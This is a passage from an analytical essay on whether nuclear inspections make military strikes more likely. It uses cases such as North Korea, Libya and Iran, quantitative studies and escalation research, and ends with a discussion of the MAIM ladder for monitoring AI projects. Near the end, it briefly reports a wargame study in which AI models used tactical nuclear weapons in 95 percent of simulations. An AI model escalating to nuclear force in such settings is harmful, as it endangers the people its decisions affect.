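North Korea announced the next month that it would leave the NPT, citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and the demand to enter sites that it called military. It thus openly connected inspection with attack. But it also had plutonium to hide, so, as with Iraq, either fear or cheating could explain its refusal.

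The fear of attack was reasonable. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the crisis, later said that his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. But according to Fuhrmann, South Korea had already considered raiding the nuclear complex at Yongbyon in 1991, well before the dispute over the waste sites. So although the inspectors' findings set off the crisis, they did not create the interest in a strike.

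An accurate finding had brought the United States and North Korea close to war, but Washington held back, partly because it expected the losses would be too great. In October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The arrangement collapsed about eight years later.

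### Libya and South Africa after they disarmed

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to eliminate the country's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In March 2011, after he used his army against an uprising, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. The United States, France, Britain and other countries bombed his forces, and rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry claimed that Washington had coaxed Libya into disarming in order to attack it.

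The dates do not fit that claim well. The bombing came more than seven years after the disarmament, Western governments had improved relations with Gaddafi in between, and the uprising was its immediate cause. Nothing suggests that the inspectors of 2003 and 2004 were preparing a war. But Libya does give states reason to fear that disarming will leave them less able to deter an attack if relations worsen again. That lesson is easy to overstate, though, because Libya never had a nuclear weapon and was probably years away from one.

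South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. It announced this in 1993 and let IAEA inspectors go wherever they asked. No state attacked it. It had kept the operating records of its enrichment plants, so the inspectors could check how much bomb material it had made. Iraq had destroyed its records and could not offer such proof.

South Africa had been in more danger of attack when its main enrichment plant was closed to inspectors. Fuhrmann writes that in the 1970s the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack the plant, but the United States was not interested. Inspections probably explain only part of South Africa's later safety, because the Cold War and the fighting with its neighbours had ended and white minority rule was ending too.

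### What predicts an attack on a nuclear programme

A handful of cases is too few to separate the effect of monitoring from that of rivalry. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) looks for more general causes statistically, using every known instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. An attack counted as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised it, argued for it in private, or asked another country for help.

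Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. In 2020, other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past fighting, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If past fighting made no difference, chance would produce a link that strong only about five times in a thousand. The rerun shows that Fuhrmann and Kreps did the calculation correctly, but it doesn't show that their explanation is right.

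None of the three factors involves inspection, so the study does not test whether monitoring makes an attack more likely. It does offer another explanation for many of the attacks in the table, since Israel had fought Iraq and Syria, and the United States had fought Iraq. Fuhrmann also cites Algeria, which was hostile to Israel and may have wanted nuclear weapons. Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors, in part because the two countries had never fought a major war.

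Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers. This seems to contradict the table, in which the two cases where the target was most able to retaliate ended without force. This may be partly because the study groups attacks with plans that governments never carried out. A government may consider a strike because it feels threatened, then drop the idea because of the damage retaliation would do, as the United States did over North Korea. The finding also concerns targets without nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from it about the superpowers, or about the United States and China today.

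Governments have sometimes considered attacking states that had nuclear weapons or nearly had them. The Soviet Union thought about striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, and India planned raids on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, when Pakistan was close to having a bomb. Neither attacked. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they missed.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their results to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack less likely than the news suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran, and its facilities were spread over many sites. Israel and the United States attacked in 2025. This counts against the forecast more than against the theory behind it, because the open conflict missing in 2012 was present by 2024, when Iran and Israel fired missiles directly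 at each other.

Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a weapons programme gives rivals a reason to settle old disputes by force before it is finished, and their comparison of many countries supports this. Inspectors can reveal how close a programme is to completion, which can calm or alarm a rival depending on what they find.

### How many attacks there have been

The number of attacks depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Fuhrmann finds that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons on more than a dozen occasions since 1941, starting with the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. Most took place during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes, the Israeli raids on Osirak and al-Kibar. Braut-Hegghammer, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), also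 argues that governments often consider such strikes and rarely carry them out.

In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Horschig (2024) counted preventive attacks of every kind from 1942 to 2023 and found an overall rise. Assassination was the most common method, followed by air strikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. An inspector who interviews staff could collect the names an assassin needs, and hiding the building's interior would not prevent this.

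These counts end before the 2025 and 2026 attacks on Iran. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, warns that the American strikes could become a precedent for other nuclear-armed states. A rate calculated from earlier decades may therefore understate the present danger.

Attacks are still very rare relative to the number of states under safeguards. The IAEA reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. It also reported that inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Over more than sixty years, foreign states have bombed nuclear sites in three countries with safeguards agreements (Iraq, Syria and Iran), or fewer than 2 percent of those with agreements. This count excludes Russia's seizure of Ukrainian power plants, which had a different purpose.

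The low figure shows that inspection does not normally end in bombing. It can't show that inspection is safe for a state with something to protect, because many of the 191 states have little or no nuclear material. It also can't show that inspection reduces the danger, because almost every country has some kind of safeguards agreement, leaving very few without one for comparison.

### Why suspicion distorts the comparison

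When a government suspects that a rival is building a bomb, it presses for more intrusive inspections and also starts to consider force. Researchers who compared heavily inspected states with lightly inspected ones would therefore find more attacks on the heavily inspected ones, even if inspections had never caused an attack.

Japan helps to separate heavy monitoring from the threat of force. Its large stock of nuclear material and its reprocessing plants have long taken up one of the biggest shares of the IAEA's inspection work, but no government that worries about proliferation has threatened to bomb them. Inspectors go to Japan because there is a lot to measure, while in Iraq and Iran they were also there because powerful governments believed the state was lying.

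The comparison could also be distorted in the other direction. A state that expects an attack may refuse inspectors, and if the attack comes, the refusal will look like the cause. Most of the targets that governments considered attacking but left alone, including Dimona, Pakistan's enrichment plant and Chinese sites in the 1960s, were not under full safeguards. So states have certainly planned attacks on programmes that no inspector had described to them. But a list of seriously considered strikes depends on leaks and archives, and probably omits plans that are still secret.

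A fair test would compare equally suspected sites with and without inspectors. The two Israeli raids and Iran before and after it reduced access in 2021 come close to this, but the two comparisons give different results. Israel bombed both the inspected reactor and the uninspected one, whereas nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants during the years of closest monitoring, when a deal also limited what the plants could do. The evidence is too limited to say whether inspection by itself makes an attack more or less likely.

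Some of the best evidence of a direct effect is the American cruise missile strike of 17 January 1993 on the Zaafaraniyah plant near Baghdad, which Fuhrmann describes as punishment for Iraq's refusal to comply fully with inspections. Unlike the 1998 bombing, it mainly targeted a site linked to the weapons programme. The plant had survived the Gulf War largely intact. American bombers had missed some other sites in 1991 partly because American officials didn't know where they were. UN inspectors had been working in Iraq for well over a year by the time of the strike, so they may have drawn attention to the plant, but the timing doesn't prove that they did. The strike also came during a wider confrontation over the no-fly zones.

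### How much a demand for inspection should alarm a government

Some kind of monitoring has come before almost every strike, because an attacker has to find its target, but that doesn't mean most monitoring leads to strikes. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other with satellites for decades without attacking. A government that receives a demand for inspection needs to know how much more often such demands come from states that plan to use force than from states that don't.

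The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government could face 1,000 possible rivals, of which 50, or 5 percent, plan to use force. Of those 50, 90 percent, or 45, demand inspections. Of the other 950, 30 percent, or 285, demand them for peaceful reasons. The government would then receive 330 demands, 45 of them from rivals planning force. A demand therefore raises the probability that a rival plans to use force from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

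That is nearly three times the starting figure, so the government has good reason to worry more. But about 86 percent of the demands still come from rivals with no plan to attack. A government that treated every demand as the start of an attack would usually be wrong, and might give up an agreement that would have made it safer.

The table changes one assumption at a time. In the rows on reciprocity, 40 percent of the rivals who demand inspections and plan to use force offer to admit inspectors in return, compared with 80 percent of those who demand inspections but don't plan to use force.

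| Situation | Demands from rivals planning force | Demands from other rivals | Chance that a demand comes from a rival planning force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some rivals demand inspections | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Every rival demands them as a matter of routine | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| The rival offers to admit inspectors in return | 18 | 228 | 7% |
| The rival refuses to admit inspectors | 27 | 57 | 32% |
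| 30% of rivals plan force, not 5% | 270 | 210 | 56% |

If every state is monitored alike, a request for inspection reveals nothing about the monitor's plans, and the probability stays at 5 percent. This is an argument for routine or automatically triggered inspections. North Korea accepted ordinary IAEA inspections in 1992 and did not announce that it would leave the NPT until the IAEA demanded a special inspection.

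Routine requests can still yield dangerous information, however, because the 5 percent of rivals that plan an attack still receive the location of every declared site. Treating all states equally only keeps a request from signaling hostile intent, and the danger from the data still depends on who can read them.

The last row helps explain why two governments can respond differently to the same request. A country that has recently been bombed during negotiations, as Iran has, may start with an estimate of the risk of attack much higher than 5 percent. A demand that would mildly worry another state could then lead it to conclude, rationally and sincerely, that an attack was more likely than not.

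Real governments do not know these percentages, and a rival can try to manipulate the signal. A state planning an attack might offer reciprocal inspections of a few unimportant sites to appear peaceful. The offer is informative only if making it is worse for a hostile state than for a peaceful one, for example because inspectors might notice the hostile state's preparations for an attack.

### Whether crises climb a ladder

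A demand for inspection would be more alarming if crises normally escalated one step at a time, because the monitored state could then expect worse to follow. Osirak partly fits that pattern. In April 1979 Israeli agents blew up parts for the reactor at a factory near Toulouse, according to Reiter, who says they may also have killed three engineers working for the programme. Israel bombed the reactor two years later. Attacks on Iran also moved from sabotage and assassination to bombing, over some fifteen years. But in Syria, Israel went from spying to an air strike with no known sabotage in between, and the superpowers monitored each other for decades without moving on to sabotage or air strikes.

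Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Escalation?*, studied a much larger set of 475 international crises since 1918. Using written histories of these crises, broken into 7,126 steps, they trained a statistical model to predict how many steps remained after each new event. An event counted as escalatory if it increased the crisis's predicted length. This let them measure an action's effect without deciding in advance how hostile it was.

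Some of the crises ended almost at once, some calmed down in stages, some began to calm down and then became hostile again, and some escalated in stages. The results did not support the view that hostile acts normally feed a spiral, or that they normally frighten the other side into backing down. Ultimatums and broken-off talks tended to come before a longer crisis. Heavy fighting and retreats tended to come near the end, perhaps because they showed both sides who was likely to win.

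Douglass and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Their measure tracks how long a crisis lasts, not how much damage it does, so a crisis that ended quickly in a crushing air strike would look like successful de-escalation. And because the data cover only crises, they leave out the years in which states monitored each other without one.

The study's list of actions classes inspections as cooperative, along with mediation and the release of prisoners. This classification is a judgment by the researchers who built the list, and it fits agreed inspections better than spying. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the signs were improving when the downing of an American U-2 spy plane led the model to predict a longer crisis. The plane was monitoring Soviet missiles without consent.

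*Understanding Escalation*, a RAND report for the US Army (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), explains why the escalation ladder is a misleading image. It implies that both sides see the same rungs in the same order and agree on which one they have reached. It also implies that leaders stay in control, since "you cannot fall up a ladder". According to the report, escalation happens when at least one side believes that the conflict has crossed an important line, even if the other side did not intend that.

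Other researchers emphasise sudden escalation. Hersman argues in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (CSIS, 2020) that a crisis can pass quickly from actions well short of war to a confrontation that threatens a country's most important forces. CNAS (2024) finds few examples of wars that began without leaders' authorisation, although incidents can make a crisis worse. These positions are compatible, because a leader can deliberately order a very large escalation.

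Wargames offer some evidence about how fear and knowledge affect that decision. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a similar weakness. Fear of their own weakness gave players no immediate reason to strike first. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because teams that could hack the enemy were more willing to attack its nuclear forces. If this holds outside the game, a monitored state has more reason to worry about a rival that believes its information is good enough for a successful attack than about a nervous one.

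Players in a wargame do not face real deaths, and the rules can shape the result, whether the players are people or AI models. An article in War on the Rocks cites a study in which 95 percent of simulations included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. In the writers' own games, by contrast, models found ways out of the crisis until the game was changed. The writers ran only a few games, but their result is a reason not to treat any single wargame as a forecast.

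MAIM's escalation ladder starts with spying and puts bombing near the top. On this evidence, a state that finds spies in its laboratories cannot conclude that sabotage will come next, because most monitoring is not followed by force. It also cannot count on sabotage as a warning before an air strike, because an attacker may skip that step.

Publishing the escalation ladder may still change how a state reads monitoring. Mazarr and colleagues list 15 factors that make an action riskier, and one is whether the rival sees it as a "possible prelude" to a wider offensive. A strategy that describes spying as the first step toward disabling an AI project encourages that reading. Its supporters can reply that publishing the steps in order tells both sides what to expect, which removes one objection to the ladder, but this works only if the target believes the attacker will keep to that order.

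The timing of a request for inspections may matter as much as how it is made. Mazarr and colleagues list an atmosphere of urgent crisis among the conditions that create special dangers. North Korea received the demand for a special inspection shortly before a major military exercise on its border, and Iraq admitted its last inspectors while an invasion force was gathering nearby. The superpowers agreed to inspections in 1987, when relations were improving and neither was preparing to attack.
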